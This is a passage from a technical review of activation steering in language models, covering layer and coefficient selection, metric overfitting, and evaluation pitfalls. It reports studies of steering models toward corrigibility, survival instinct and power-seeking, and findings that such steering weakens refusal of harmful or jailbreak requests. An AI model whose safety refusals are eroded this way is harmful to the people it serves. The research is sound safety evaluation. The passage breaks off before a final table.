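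Five models and three layer counts give 15 comparisons with simultaneous steering. The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10, tied in 1 and lost in 4. But TopoSteer has two variants. The standard one uses the differences as they are, while the other rescales each to length 1 before building the tree. In the paper's results, the standard variant wins 7, loses 7 and ties 1.

The reported count of 10 wins fits the unit-length variant alone. It also fits taking the better variant in each comparison, which would favour TopoSteer because LayerNavigator has only one version. The paper may have counted either way, but its text reports gains from both variants.

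The success of the unit-length variant does not support the argument for TopoSteer, which is that earlier scores do not account for how far the differences extend. Rescaling every difference to length 1 discards most of that information. The remaining spread comes from differences that point in different directions, which LayerNavigator's consistency term penalises.

The random choices provide a common baseline for all the scores. The next table is calculated from the same 15 comparisons.

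| Score | Times better than random | Average difference from random (points) | Same, without Qwen-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminability alone | 5 of 15 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| LayerNavigator | 13 of 15 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| TopoSteer, standard | 12 of 15 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| TopoSteer, unit length | 13 of 15 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

LayerNavigator and both variants of TopoSteer usually beat a random middle layer, but mostly by only one or two points. The random baseline uses one fixed seed, so a different seed could change the smaller differences.

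Most of the unit-length variant's advantage comes from Qwen-3B. When choosing a single layer in that model, the variant picked the last one (layer 35, counting from 0) for all six traits, so a fixed rule of steering at the last layer would have given the same result. Billa's logit-lens score had a similar problem, since always choosing layer 24 did nearly as well.

The clearest failure of discriminability was also on Qwen-3B. For conscientiousness, the three most discriminative layers were 21, 22 and 23, and steering at all three lowered the probability of the matching answer from 69 to 51 percent. Steering at layers 33 to 35, which the unit-length variant selected, raised it to 85 percent.

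Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues also tried many other combinations of geometric score, distance measure and number of layers. The best combination for each model and trait matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases. They call this an upper bound because they picked the winners after seeing the test results. No single combination was best for every model and trait.

### Why the studies disagree

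Hundia and colleagues found that choosing layers by d′ works well. Discriminability is nearly the same measure, but in the TopoSteer experiments, layers chosen by discriminability did worse than random layers in 10 of 15 comparisons. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

The coefficient is probably the most important difference between the two studies. Hundia and colleagues tried five coefficients at each layer and kept the best. The TopoSteer experiments used α = 1 everywhere, so they tested each layer at only one strength. Their results suggest that α = 1 was too weak in some models and unsuitable in others. With layers chosen by discriminability, increasing the number of steered layers from one to three raised the average in Llama-8B from 79.7 to 84.1 percent but lowered it in Qwen-3B from 61.1 to 56.4 percent. A layer with a good direction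 can do badly in such a test because α = 1 is too weak or too strong for it.

The two studies also measured success against different baselines. A method could recover 83 percent of a sweep's improvement and still do no better than a random middle layer, if a random middle layer would also recover about 83 percent. Hundia and colleagues' main results do not include random layers, and the TopoSteer table does not include the best layer found by testing every layer with its best coefficient.

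The range of candidate layers also matters. Hundia and colleagues never considered layers 0 to 9, while the TopoSteer scores could select any layer. The random baseline chose only from the middle third, where steering often works, so it was harder to beat than random selection from the whole model would have been.

Accuracy changes only when the model's preferred answer changes. If steering raises the probability of the matching answer from 0.55 to 0.95, the average probability rises but accuracy stays the same. A layer that only makes the model more confident in answers it already prefers would look good in the TopoSteer experiments, which measure average probability, and useless in those of Hundia and colleagues, which measure accuracy.

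Finally, the tasks differ in what steering has to change. Billa's factual completions require one particular word, which may be why late layers worked so well. The traits in the TopoSteer experiments and the behaviours in Hundia and colleagues' experiments are more abstract. The right answer also alternates between two tokens from question to question, so pushing the model toward one token would not help on average.

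A fair comparison would calculate every score from the same contrast pairs, use the best coefficient at each layer, and include several randomly drawn layers and a fixed middle layer. Anyone who has swept every layer can do this without more steered runs, because the sweep contains the result for whichever layer a score selects.

### Replacing a sweep or shortening it

The TopoSteer experiments include one method that tests layers, W2S-Multi. It steers at candidate layers on labelled prompts and learns from the results which layers to use for each input. Averaged over all models, traits and numbers of layers, W2S-Multi reached 81.3 percent, compared with 78.9 percent for standard TopoSteer, but it took 15.9 minutes for the six traits instead of 8.4.

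This comparison favours testing, but W2S-Multi can choose different layers for different inputs, which may account for some of its advantage. The unit-length variant of TopoSteer would have averaged 81.5 percent, slightly more than W2S-Multi, because of its very high scores in Qwen-3B, though W2S-Multi was better in the other four models. Without testing, an experimenter could not have known which of the two TopoSteer variants to trust in Qwen-3B.

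The evidence therefore supports using these scores to shorten a sweep, but not to replace it. None of them gives a coefficient, so some steered runs are necessary anyway. Robertson and colleagues used activations this way when they narrowed their Bayesian search to 15 layers.

Shortening the sweep matters most for free text, since a full grid remains practical for multiple-choice questions on a small model. In Hundia and colleagues' setup, testing three layers instead of all 22 cuts the replies a judge has to read from 3,520 to 480.

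For most behaviours, d′ is a reasonable score for shortlisting layers. It doesn't require a single correct token, and it has the best evidence on free text, at least for vectors averaged over the reply. But its top three layers are often adjacent. In Qwen-3B, the three most discriminative layers were adjacent for all six traits, so testing them would have covered only one small region of the model.

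A safer shortlist includes the two or three layers with the highest d′, a layer near the middle if none of those is, and one late layer. Testing five layers at five relative strengths takes 25 runs, compared with 160 for every layer of a 32-layer model. If none of the five layers works, the experimenter should test the others before concluding that the vector doesn't work. In Qwen-3B, someone who tested only layers 21 to 23 for conscientiousness could have given up on a vector that worked well at layers 33 to 35.

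## How a chosen setting overfits the metric that selected it

A sweep over a full grid or a shortlist of layers keeps the setting with the highest score. That score usually overstates how well the steering works, for two reasons, both of which people call overfitting. Scores are noisy, so the highest of many tends to come from a setting that got lucky on the validation examples. The selection metric is also an imperfect measure of the target behaviour, so the highest score may come from a setting where the metric is unusually inaccurate.

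If the metric and the behaviour are on the same scale, the total error splits into these two parts:

winning score − real behaviour = (winning score − average score on new examples) + (average score on new examples − real behaviour)

Testing the chosen setting on new examples reveals the first part but not the second, because the test still uses the same metric.

### Luck in the best of many scores

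If a setting has a true accuracy of p, its measured accuracy on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 50, this is about 0.07, so the setting could easily score 0.43 or 0.57.

Suppose that all 110 settings in a grid like that of Hundia and colleagues have a true accuracy of 0.50, and that their errors are independent. This is like asking 110 people to toss a fair coin 50 times each. The luckiest gets about 34 heads. The largest of 110 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.54 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here is about 0.07, so the best setting would score about 2.54 × 0.07, or 0.18, above its true accuracy. Its measured accuracy would be about 0.68, even though it is no better than the other 109.

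The next table gives the expected size of this bias for equally good, independent settings with a true accuracy of 0.50.

| Settings compared | 50 examples | 200 examples | 800 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 110 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of settings tried. Cutting a sweep from 110 settings to 15 removes only a third of the bias, while using four times as many examples halves it.

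If all the settings are equally good, noise makes the reported score wrong but doesn't lead to a worse choice. It does lead to worse choices when a few good settings compete with many mediocre ones. Under the same assumptions, a setting with a true accuracy of 0.60 would usually score below the highest scorer among 109 settings with a true accuracy of 0.50.

### Why the real bias is smaller

In a real sweep, the errors of different settings are correlated, because every setting is tested on the same validation questions and neighbouring settings produce the same answer to most of them. For example, steering at layer 14 with α = 2 probably gets mostly the same questions right as steering at layer 15 with α = 2.

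Each score's error then has a shared part and a part of its own. If the validation questions happen to be easy, every score goes up, which has little influence on which setting wins. Only the separate parts matter for the selection. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the separate part has a share 1 − ρ of the variance, and the bias becomes

2.54 · 0.07 · √(1 − ρ)

This gives 0.13 for ρ = 0.5, 0.08 for ρ = 0.8 and 0.04 for ρ = 0.95. In practice the correlation is high between neighbouring settings and lower between distant ones, so no single value of ρ describes a sweep exactly.

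Real settings also differ in quality. If one has a true accuracy of 0.90 and the rest are below 0.60, luck will almost never change which one wins, and the winner's measured score will be close to its true accuracy on average.

A separate test set removes the remaining bias, but only if it plays no part in choosing the setting. If an experimenter sees a poor test score, widens the grid and tests again on the same set, that set has become more validation data.

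Selection bias can be small in practice. In the comparison of behaviour and capability covered in a later section, gains on validation questions closely matched gains on test questions, but the effects on free text were uneven. Testing on more questions of the same kind would not have revealed this unevenness.

### High scores without the behaviour

A metric with a low average error rate can still select a bad setting if its errors are concentrated at a few settings. Suppose a judge marks whether each reply is honest. At a moderate coefficient, 50 percent of replies are honest, and the judge wrongly passes 4 percent of the others, which gives a score of 0.52. At a high coefficient, only 20 percent are honest, but many of the others repeat phrases such as "to be honest", and the judge wrongly passes 60 percent of them. This gives a score of 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68, so the sweep selects the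 high coefficient.

The judge might agree with human readers on 95 percent of all replies in the sweep if most settings never produce such phrases. This overall agreement does little to prevent a bad choice, because choosing the highest score favours settings where the judge is too generous. The high coefficient would score about 0.68 again on new prompts.

### Forced choices

A forced-choice test gives the model the possible answers, but in ordinary use the model has to write its own. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this difference in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, using the corrigibility vector that Panickssery and colleagues had built for Llama 2 7B Chat. They applied it at the same layer, 13, with a coefficient of 2. A system prompt told the model never to let anyone change it.

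They then asked whether the model would authorise a change that made its tone more formal. When the prompt included the options "Yes" and "No", the steered model chose "Yes". Without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. Each result is a single randomly sampled reply, so this example does not show how often the two formats disagree.

New multiple-choice questions would not reveal this failure, because they also supply the answer that the model fails to produce on its own. The multiple-choice format can also introduce other errors. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that some vectors partly steer the model towards a particular answer format, such as one of the letters, rather than towards the behaviour.

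Forced choice also measures only the preference for one answer over another. Suppose the model would write a certain patient answer and a certain impatient one with probability 0.02 each, and steering toward impatience lowers these probabilities to 0.002 and 0.01. The impatient answer's share of the two rises from 50 to 83 percent, but the model is now half as likely to write it.

Pres and colleagues found a similar pattern by measuring the behaviour and its opposite separately. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, they had GPT-4 write one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that showed its opposite. They then compared each continuation's normalised likelihood with and without steering. They focused mainly on the cases where the unsteered model had the weakest preference for the behaviour.

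In the hardest quarter of cases, steering toward impatience lowered the average log-likelihood of the opposing continuations by 0.05 but also lowered that of the impatient ones by 0.02. This would count as a success under a score based only on the difference between the two. Sycophancy steering changed both sides by 0.01 or less. By contrast, Inference-Time Intervention, which changes selected attention heads, raised the likelihood of truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered that of false ones by 0.08.

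These results show that a setting carried over from multiple-choice experiments can have little effect on longer text. They don't rule out that another setting would have worked, because the experiment tried only one layer and one coefficient for these vectors. GPT-4's continuations may also be unlike anything Llama would write, as Pres and colleagues acknowledge.

Free text can also hide a real effect. In another example from Pres and colleagues, a model steered toward impatience was told to be farsighted and had to complete a sentence about getting a car now or a better one in a year. It wrote "latter", as if the steering had failed, but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and the impatient words among the ten most likely tokens added up to about 0.57. Another random draw could easily have produced the opposite answer. They therefore recommend that evaluations use open-ended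 contexts and take the model's probabilities into account. Evaluations should also allow comparisons between behaviours and include the unsteered model, they add.

Even a vector built from free text may not transfer to a different writing task. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors from positive and negative examples of writing styles, then used them for summaries and emails in two models. Steering could become less effective in the new tasks, and its effectiveness varied substantially between traits.

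### Word counts and automatic classifiers

Counting words is an easy way to score free text. To test steering toward weddings, Turner and colleagues counted words such as "wedding", "bride" and "honeymoon". A reply that repeats "bride" a hundred times would score very well on this measure. If a setting produces such replies, testing it on more prompts would not reveal the problem, because the new replies would score just as well.

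Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian looked for this kind of failure in longer text in *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025; Findings of EACL 2026). They steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models while the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. Topic scores were based on lists of typical words, and most of the other scores came from trained classifiers.

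Steering raised the topic, sentiment and readability scores. At high strengths, it also led to invented facts and repetition. To check the automatic scores, Braun and colleagues had a judge model rate 250 summaries on scales from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for positive coefficients, apparently with the readability vector. A higher automatic score means simpler text.

| α | Automatic readability score | Simplicity | Faithfulness to source | Fluency |
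|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | −0.8 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Choosing the coefficient by the automatic score would give α = 2, where fluency is less than half its unsteered value. The judge's simplicity rating would not identify the better setting either, because it is 0.94 both at α = 0.5, which does almost no damage, and at α = 1.5, which makes the text clearly less fluent and less faithful. With 250 summaries, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

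A summary steered toward positive sentiment can be fluent and score well while misreporting its source. One news article described criticism of the airline Finnair for wrongly claiming that it did not fly over Ukraine. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model, steered toward positive sentiment at α = 1.5, wrote that people had praised Finnair for reassuring its passengers, and that the airline had admitted to not flying over Ukraine, to the passengers' great relief. A sentiment classifier would give this summary a high score for the praise, even though the model invented it. Testing on new articles would not reveal such errors unless someone compared the summaries with their sources.

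Braun and colleagues made that comparison by hand for 25 news summaries per setting. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they found 4 contradictions of the source without steering, 10 with negative sentiment steering and 9 with positive. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the counts were 1, 3 and 4. The samples are too small to give precise rates, but in both models the count was higher with steering in either direction than without it.

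Toxicity steering produced the clearest failure. The models had been trained to avoid toxic language, and steering strong enough to overcome this training often made them repeat swear words instead of writing a summary. In the smallest Llama model at α = 2, the average toxicity score was 0.27 with one classifier and 0.04 with another. In the same model, raising α from 1 to 2 made the text slightly simpler according to one readability classifier and slightly harder according to the other, so the choice of coefficient would have depended on which classifier was used. Scoring the same replies with a second classifier takes little extra work, and it is worth reading the text when the two disagree.

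The study used middle-to-late layers without searching for the best one, so another layer might allow stronger steering before the text degrades. Combining steering with a prompt reduced the strength required. In Gemma 3 12B, a coefficient of 0.5 with a matching prompt changed sentiment about as much as a coefficient of 1.5 without one.

### AxBench and combined scores

A judge that rates only the presence of a concept has the same weakness as a word count. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having a judge separately score each reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which Louapre also used for the Eiffel Tower.

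The following invented scores are for a model steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge and asked how to remove a coffee stain.

| Reply | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge's name, repeated endlessly | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A fluent essay on the bridge | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Good advice with no mention of the bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
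| Good advice with a passing mention of the bridge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Bridge-themed advice that would ruin the fabric | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The harmonic mean is zero for a repetitive reply, an essay that ignores the question, or a good reply with no sign of steering. But the last example reply gets full marks, because none of the three scores requires its advice to be correct. One judge also gives all three scores, so a single misreading can affect more than one. Replies stop after at most 128 tokens, so the score misses any later breakdown.

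The main comparison covers 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, at two layers in each. For each concept, the model answers ten instructions at 14 steering strengths. The strength with the highest overall score on five of the instructions is then evaluated on the other five.

The second set of instructions matters a great deal because five replies are a small sample. Suppose that at every strength, each reply has a one-in-five chance of scoring 1.2 and otherwise scores zero, so the true average is 0.24. If the 14 strengths had independent errors, the best one would average about 0.64 on the five instructions used to select it and 0.24 on the other five. The split removes this inflation but doesn't make the choice of strength less noisy. Averaging over hundreds of concepts makes the comparison between methods much more precise than the choice of strength for any one concept.

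The experiments also show why the concept score alone would be a poor selection metric. Increasing the steering strength lowered the instruction score for every method. The concept score rose and then fell at the earlier of the two layers, but kept rising across roughly the whole range at the later one. Selecting by concept score alone at the later layer would therefore tend to choose the largest strength available, where the instruction score was lowest.

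The difference in means was among the best methods for detecting whether a concept was present in text, but its combined score averaged only 0.24 out of 2, compared with 0.89 for prompting the model. Similarly, when AxBench chose the sparse autoencoder features that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92 (1 is perfect), but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

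A type of vector that scores low on this benchmark may still be useful. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders could come close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, after a supervised procedure had selected and labelled the features. The original ranking therefore partly reflected how the features were chosen and described.

### Evidence that forced-choice results carry over

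Im and Li's comparison gives some support to multiple-choice testing. The difference in means performed best on all seven behaviours in that format, and they then repeated the test with open-ended questions. They built new vectors from free-text answers, steered at layer 13 with coefficients of 1 and −1, and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 10. The table shows the rating under positive steering minus the rating under negative steering.

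| Behaviour | Difference in means | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-box tendency (a preference in a decision puzzle) | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0 |
| Self-awareness | 0.76 | 0 |
| Survival instinct | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 0.44 | 2.52 |
| Average | 1.09 | 1.65 |

The difference in means came first on four behaviours and second on the other three, and the two methods based on principal components mostly had very small effects. The ranking of methods therefore stayed largely the same when the format changed, as Im and Li conclude. But the classifier has a higher average effect than the difference in means, as calculated here from their results, because its effect on corrigibility is very large. The difference in means also had an effect below half a point, on a ten-point scale, for three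 of the seven behaviours.

This is evidence about methods more than settings. The free-text test used new vectors, so it does not show that a vector and coefficient chosen on multiple-choice questions will work in free text. The coefficient was fixed at 1 or −1, so the classifier's vector and the difference in means may have had different relative strengths. Im and Li used the difference in means to compare layers before choosing layer 13, which could favour that method over the others.

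On multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already preferred the right answer, they found that steering with the difference in means lowered that answer's average probability for all seven behaviours. The loss was 53 percentage points for survival instinct. The average over all questions hid this harm because steering helped so much on the others.

Multiple-choice questions are still useful for ruling out layers and coefficients that have no effect, because many of them are quick to run. The final choice has to be based on scores from the kind of text the model will write.

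### Harms outside the metric

Even a perfect measure of the intended behaviour leaves out everything else that steering changes, and some of these changes affect safety. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three chat models toward or away from corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. None of the steering vectors was meant to affect how the models handled harmful requests. They then tested the models on such requests, including versions designed to get around safety training. The table gives the average percentage of these requests that received an unsafe answer.

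| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 |

Li and Kasneci cite several other papers from 2026 that also found that apparently harmless vectors can weaken safety behaviour. One explanation is that the steering vector overlaps with directions in the residual stream that control refusal. In earlier work that Li and Kasneci describe, the cosine between a steering vector and the main refusal direction predicted how much safety declined.

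Overlap with one known direction explains only part of the problem. Removing the main refusal direction from the steering vectors lowered the average for Qwen2.5-7B only from 35.0 to 33.6 percent. Li and Kasneci instead used training to find a direction to remove, with limits on how much the intended effect could change and how many harmless requests the model could newly refuse. This lowered the average to 15.7 percent, below the unsteered level. At least part of the loss of safety was therefore separate from the intended effect, and a sweep scored only on the intended effect does not favor vectors or settings that avoid that loss.

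A larger test set for self-awareness would not reveal weaker refusals, since its questions contain no harmful requests. Coherence ratings would not reveal them either, because an unsafe answer can be fluent. Nguyen and colleagues estimate side effects from activations, independently of the behaviour metric, but their evidence for the estimate is accuracy on general benchmarks, not refusal of harmful requests.

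Braun and colleagues found that steering one of their four text properties generally left the other three unchanged until the text degraded. However, steering toxicity also made the summaries more negative. They could report this only because they scored all four properties in every experiment, but they would not have detected a change in how the model answers harmful requests.

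## When one layer and coefficient do not suit every input

Most scores used to choose a setting are averages over many inputs. An average can rise even when steering makes the behaviour less likely on a large share of those inputs, so the setting that scores best in a sweep may still be unreliable on individual prompts.

### How an average hides reversed inputs

In this invented example, a model answers six forced-choice questions at three coefficients. Each entry is the model's score for the answer that matches the behaviour minus its score for the other answer, so it is positive when the matching answer scores higher. The last column gives each question's steerability, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to its three entries.

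| Question | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Mean | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mean rises by 1 for every unit of α, which hides the fact that positive steering lowers the score on questions 5 and 6, a third of the set. If the trends continued to α = 2, the mean would rise to 2 and a sweep would select the larger coefficient, although question 6 would fall to −4.

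No positive coefficient helps on question 6, and a smaller one only reduces the harm. To avoid the harm entirely, the experimenter would have to leave that question unsteered, reverse the sign, or use another layer or vector.

### Evidence from 40 datasets

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that reversals like these are common. Tan, Chanin and colleagues used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of which a language model had written to test one trait, such as narcissism, a religious belief or willingness to accept a new goal. They built a vector from 40 percent of each dataset and kept 10 percent for validation and 50 percent for testing. They then steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at layer 21, with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line for each question as in the example.

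Steerability varied widely between questions in every dataset. For behaviours that responded well, such as accepting a neutral change of goal, most questions had steerability close to the typical value. For behaviours that responded weakly, such as preferring an immediate reward, the questions often formed two clusters, one of which sometimes had negative steerability. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the questions.

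A badly chosen layer doesn't seem to explain why steering works poorly on some datasets. When Tan and colleagues repeated the layer sweep on the worst of these datasets, the best layer was almost always the same as before.

The answer format explains part of the variation. Some vectors worked better when the matching answer was (A) and others when it was (B), and in many datasets steering toward "Yes" was easier than steering toward "No". Suppose each unit of α raises the score of the matching answer by 1 and also raises the score of "Yes" by 2. Steerability is then 3 on questions where "Yes" matches the behaviour and −1 on questions where "No" does. If there are equally many of both, the average steerability is 1, even though the vector steers the model away from the behaviour on half of the questions.

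Tan and colleagues balanced the letters and the words in the data used to build the vectors, but the bias remained. Correcting the model's ordinary preference for one letter would not remove it, because that changes the starting score but not the slope. In some datasets the format accounted for a large share of the variation, but in others most of the variation had no known cause.

### Changed prompts

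A vector built with one prompt often has to work with others. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions for or against the target behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans", to the system prompt or the user's message. They rescaled vectors built with different prompts to the same length.

If steering worked well for a behaviour under the ordinary prompt, it usually worked well under the changed prompts too (the rank correlation was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen). But steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen.

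Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though the correlations between the difference in behaviour and the quality of transfer were weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). This is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model when it is not already behaving as they wish.

Behaviours that were easier to steer in one model also tended to be easier to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But all the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, so the shared answer format could explain some of the agreement between models.

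### What later experiments confirmed and revised

*Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested 13 of the same datasets on the same two models. Overall, with the best fixed layer for each behaviour, 75 percent of questions in Llama and 83 percent in Qwen had positive steerability, so steering failed to help on the rest. In Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, only 52 percent responded in the intended direction.

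Gadgil and colleagues ran a separate layer sweep for each question and found that the best layer was, on average, 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 away in Qwen. Using each question's own best layer would have raised steerability by an average of 55 percent in Llama and 86 percent in Qwen. A dataset can therefore have a stable best layer, as Tan's group found, even though many of its questions would do better at other layers.

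Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, found the "Yes" bias again in Llama 3 8B. Steering the same layers for every question worsened results where "No" matched the trait but improved them by roughly 10 to 19 percentage points where "Yes" did. They also found that choosing better layers did not correct many of the model's errors. On 155 of the 206 test questions where the model strongly preferred the wrong answer, it kept that answer under every method they tried, including an exhaustive search that used the answer key.

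### Predicting the best layer for each input

The best layer for a question is known only after steering at every layer and comparing the results with the right answer, which a deployed system can't do. *Where to Steer* trains a predictor to guess it from the prompt:

1. For each of about 400 training questions, steer at every layer and record the layer with the highest steerability.
2. Convert the question into a vector with a text-embedding model.
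3. Train a small neural network to predict the recorded layer from that vector, leaving out layers that were never the best for any training question.
4. For a new prompt, compute the embedding, predict a layer, and add that layer's steering vector there.

The first step needs no more steered runs than an ordinary layer sweep, which also scores every question at every layer but keeps only the averages. Training the network takes about a second.

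| | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Questions helped, fixed layer | Questions helped, predicted layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.26 | 1.50 | 75% | 85% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | 1.49 | 1.68 | 83% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 0.99 | 52% | 78% |

Steerability rose by 19 percent in Llama and 12 percent in the older Qwen model, far less than it would have with perfect knowledge of the best layer. The predictor was only moderately accurate, but it didn't need to be exact, because steering each question at its second- or third-best layer still beat the fixed layer on average. The fourth-best layer did worse. The predictor also beat the fixed layer under all four kinds of changed prompt, although it was trained only on the ordinary prompt.

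These comparisons do not equalise relative strength, so some of the gain may come from choosing layers where the same α steers more strongly.

Gadgil and colleagues also tested a method that predicts a separate steering vector for each input, and this helped more than predicting the layer. In Llama, the predicted vector reached a steerability of 2.10 at a fixed layer, compared with 1.50 for the ordinary vector at a predicted layer. Predicting both the vector and the layer gave 2.36.

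They also report tests on "open-ended generation", but the steerability score in these tests compares the probabilities of two answers the experimenters supply. On safety questions in Llama, the predictor raised average steerability from −0.05 to 0.86, but the share of questions that moved the right way rose only from 48 to 56 percent. A few large successes can produce such a result. A judge found no clear loss of fluency or coherence in text the steered models wrote, but did not rate whether the behaviour had changed.

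### Steering no more layers than necessary

Nelwan and Wicaksono extend the idea to several layers with W2S-Multi, which was compared with TopoSteer earlier. They steer each of the 32 layers alone on the training questions and train a small network to rank the layers for a new prompt. A separate classifier predicts whether "Yes" or "No" matches the trait.

The number of layers depends on the prompt. The procedure steers at the top-ranked layer, checks the probability of the predicted answer, adds the next layer in the ranking and checks again. It stops when the probability no longer rises much, or when the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" falls too low, which is a sign that the output is degrading. It keeps the number of layers that gave the best result. It uses at most five layers if the unsteered model already gives the predicted answer a probability of at least 0.5, and at most three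 otherwise.

The tests covered six yes-or-no traits in two models. The next table shows the average gain in the probability of the matching answer with three steered layers, calculated from the results for each trait. It excludes questions where the unsteered model already gave that answer a probability of at least 99 percent.

| How the three layers were chosen | Llama 3 8B (points) | Aya Expanse 8B (points) |
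|---|---|---|
| Same for every question, by LayerNavigator | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Same for every question, using the test answers | 24.1 | 14.6 |
| Separately for each question, by W2S-Multi | 30.3 | 15.1 |
| Best set for each question, using the test answers | 32.5 | 21.7 |

W2S-Multi came close to the best possible choice in Llama, but in Aya it did hardly any better than a fixed set of layers, which had an unfair advantage because it was chosen using the test answers. Some of the Aya results are imprecise because they come from as few as eight questions.

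The rule for stopping early kept almost all of the gain from steering three layers, while using an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. In Llama, it also cut the average rise in perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is under another model) from 9.4 to 5.6. By contrast, steering the same five layers on every question turned more right answers wrong (249) than wrong answers right (228), even when the layers were chosen using the test answers.

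The coefficient followed a fixed schedule throughout, so these results don't show how well a fixed set of layers would work with a smaller, tuned α. The method also depends on predicting the desired answer, which the classifier did correctly for about 97 percent of the questions. Such a classifier could almost answer yes-or-no questions without steering, while a request for a letter or a summary has no single right answer to predict.

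### Changing the strength at each token

Adapting the strength mainly addresses oversteering. The theory by Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts that the best strength, α, depends on the prompt, and the same reasoning applies to each token of a reply. Three rules set α in different ways.

A KL limit uses the largest coefficient that keeps the change in the next-token probabilities below a threshold κ:

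α = the largest a for which Σ pₐ(z)·log(pₐ(z)/p₀(z)) ≤ κ

Here p₀ is the unsteered probability of token z, pₐ is its probability at coefficient a, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. In a real model, finding this value takes an unsteered run and several steered runs for every token.

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, set the limit on the activation instead. They collect activations from prompts on which the model shows the behaviour without steering, compress them to a few dimensions, and measure how far a new activation is from the average, allowing for the spread in each direction. They then use the largest α that keeps the steered activation within the distance that contains 95 percent of the collected activations. A quadratic formula gives this α directly. If no α brings the activation within that distance, they use the one that brings it closest.

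Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, estimate whether a token needs steering at all. At each steered layer, they train a simple classifier to distinguish sentences with unwanted content from neutral control sentences. Its output g(h), between 0 and 1, scales the push. When the underlying method adds a vector, their rule becomes

h ← h + λ·g(h)·v

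where λ is the maximum coefficient. A token that looks neutral gets almost no push, and one that looks clearly unwanted gets nearly all of λv.

The toy model from the first section shows how the last rule works. Its steering vector is v = (2, 0), and the two coordinates of h are the scores for "now" and "later". Suppose that patience is the unwanted behaviour, that λ = 1, and that the classifier is

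g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(2(x − 3)))

where x is the first coordinate. At the first token, h = (1, 3) and g = 0.98, so the rule adds (1.96, 0) and the probability of "now" rises from 0.12 to 0.49. At the second, h = (3, 3) and g = 0.5, so the rule adds half the vector and the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73. At the third, h = (5, 3) and g = 0.02. The push is only (0.04, 0), and the probability stays at 0.88.

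The next table compares all three rules on the same tokens. The KL limit is 0.1, and the boundary for In-Distribution Steering is at x = 6. Each cell gives the coefficient, then the steered probability of "now".

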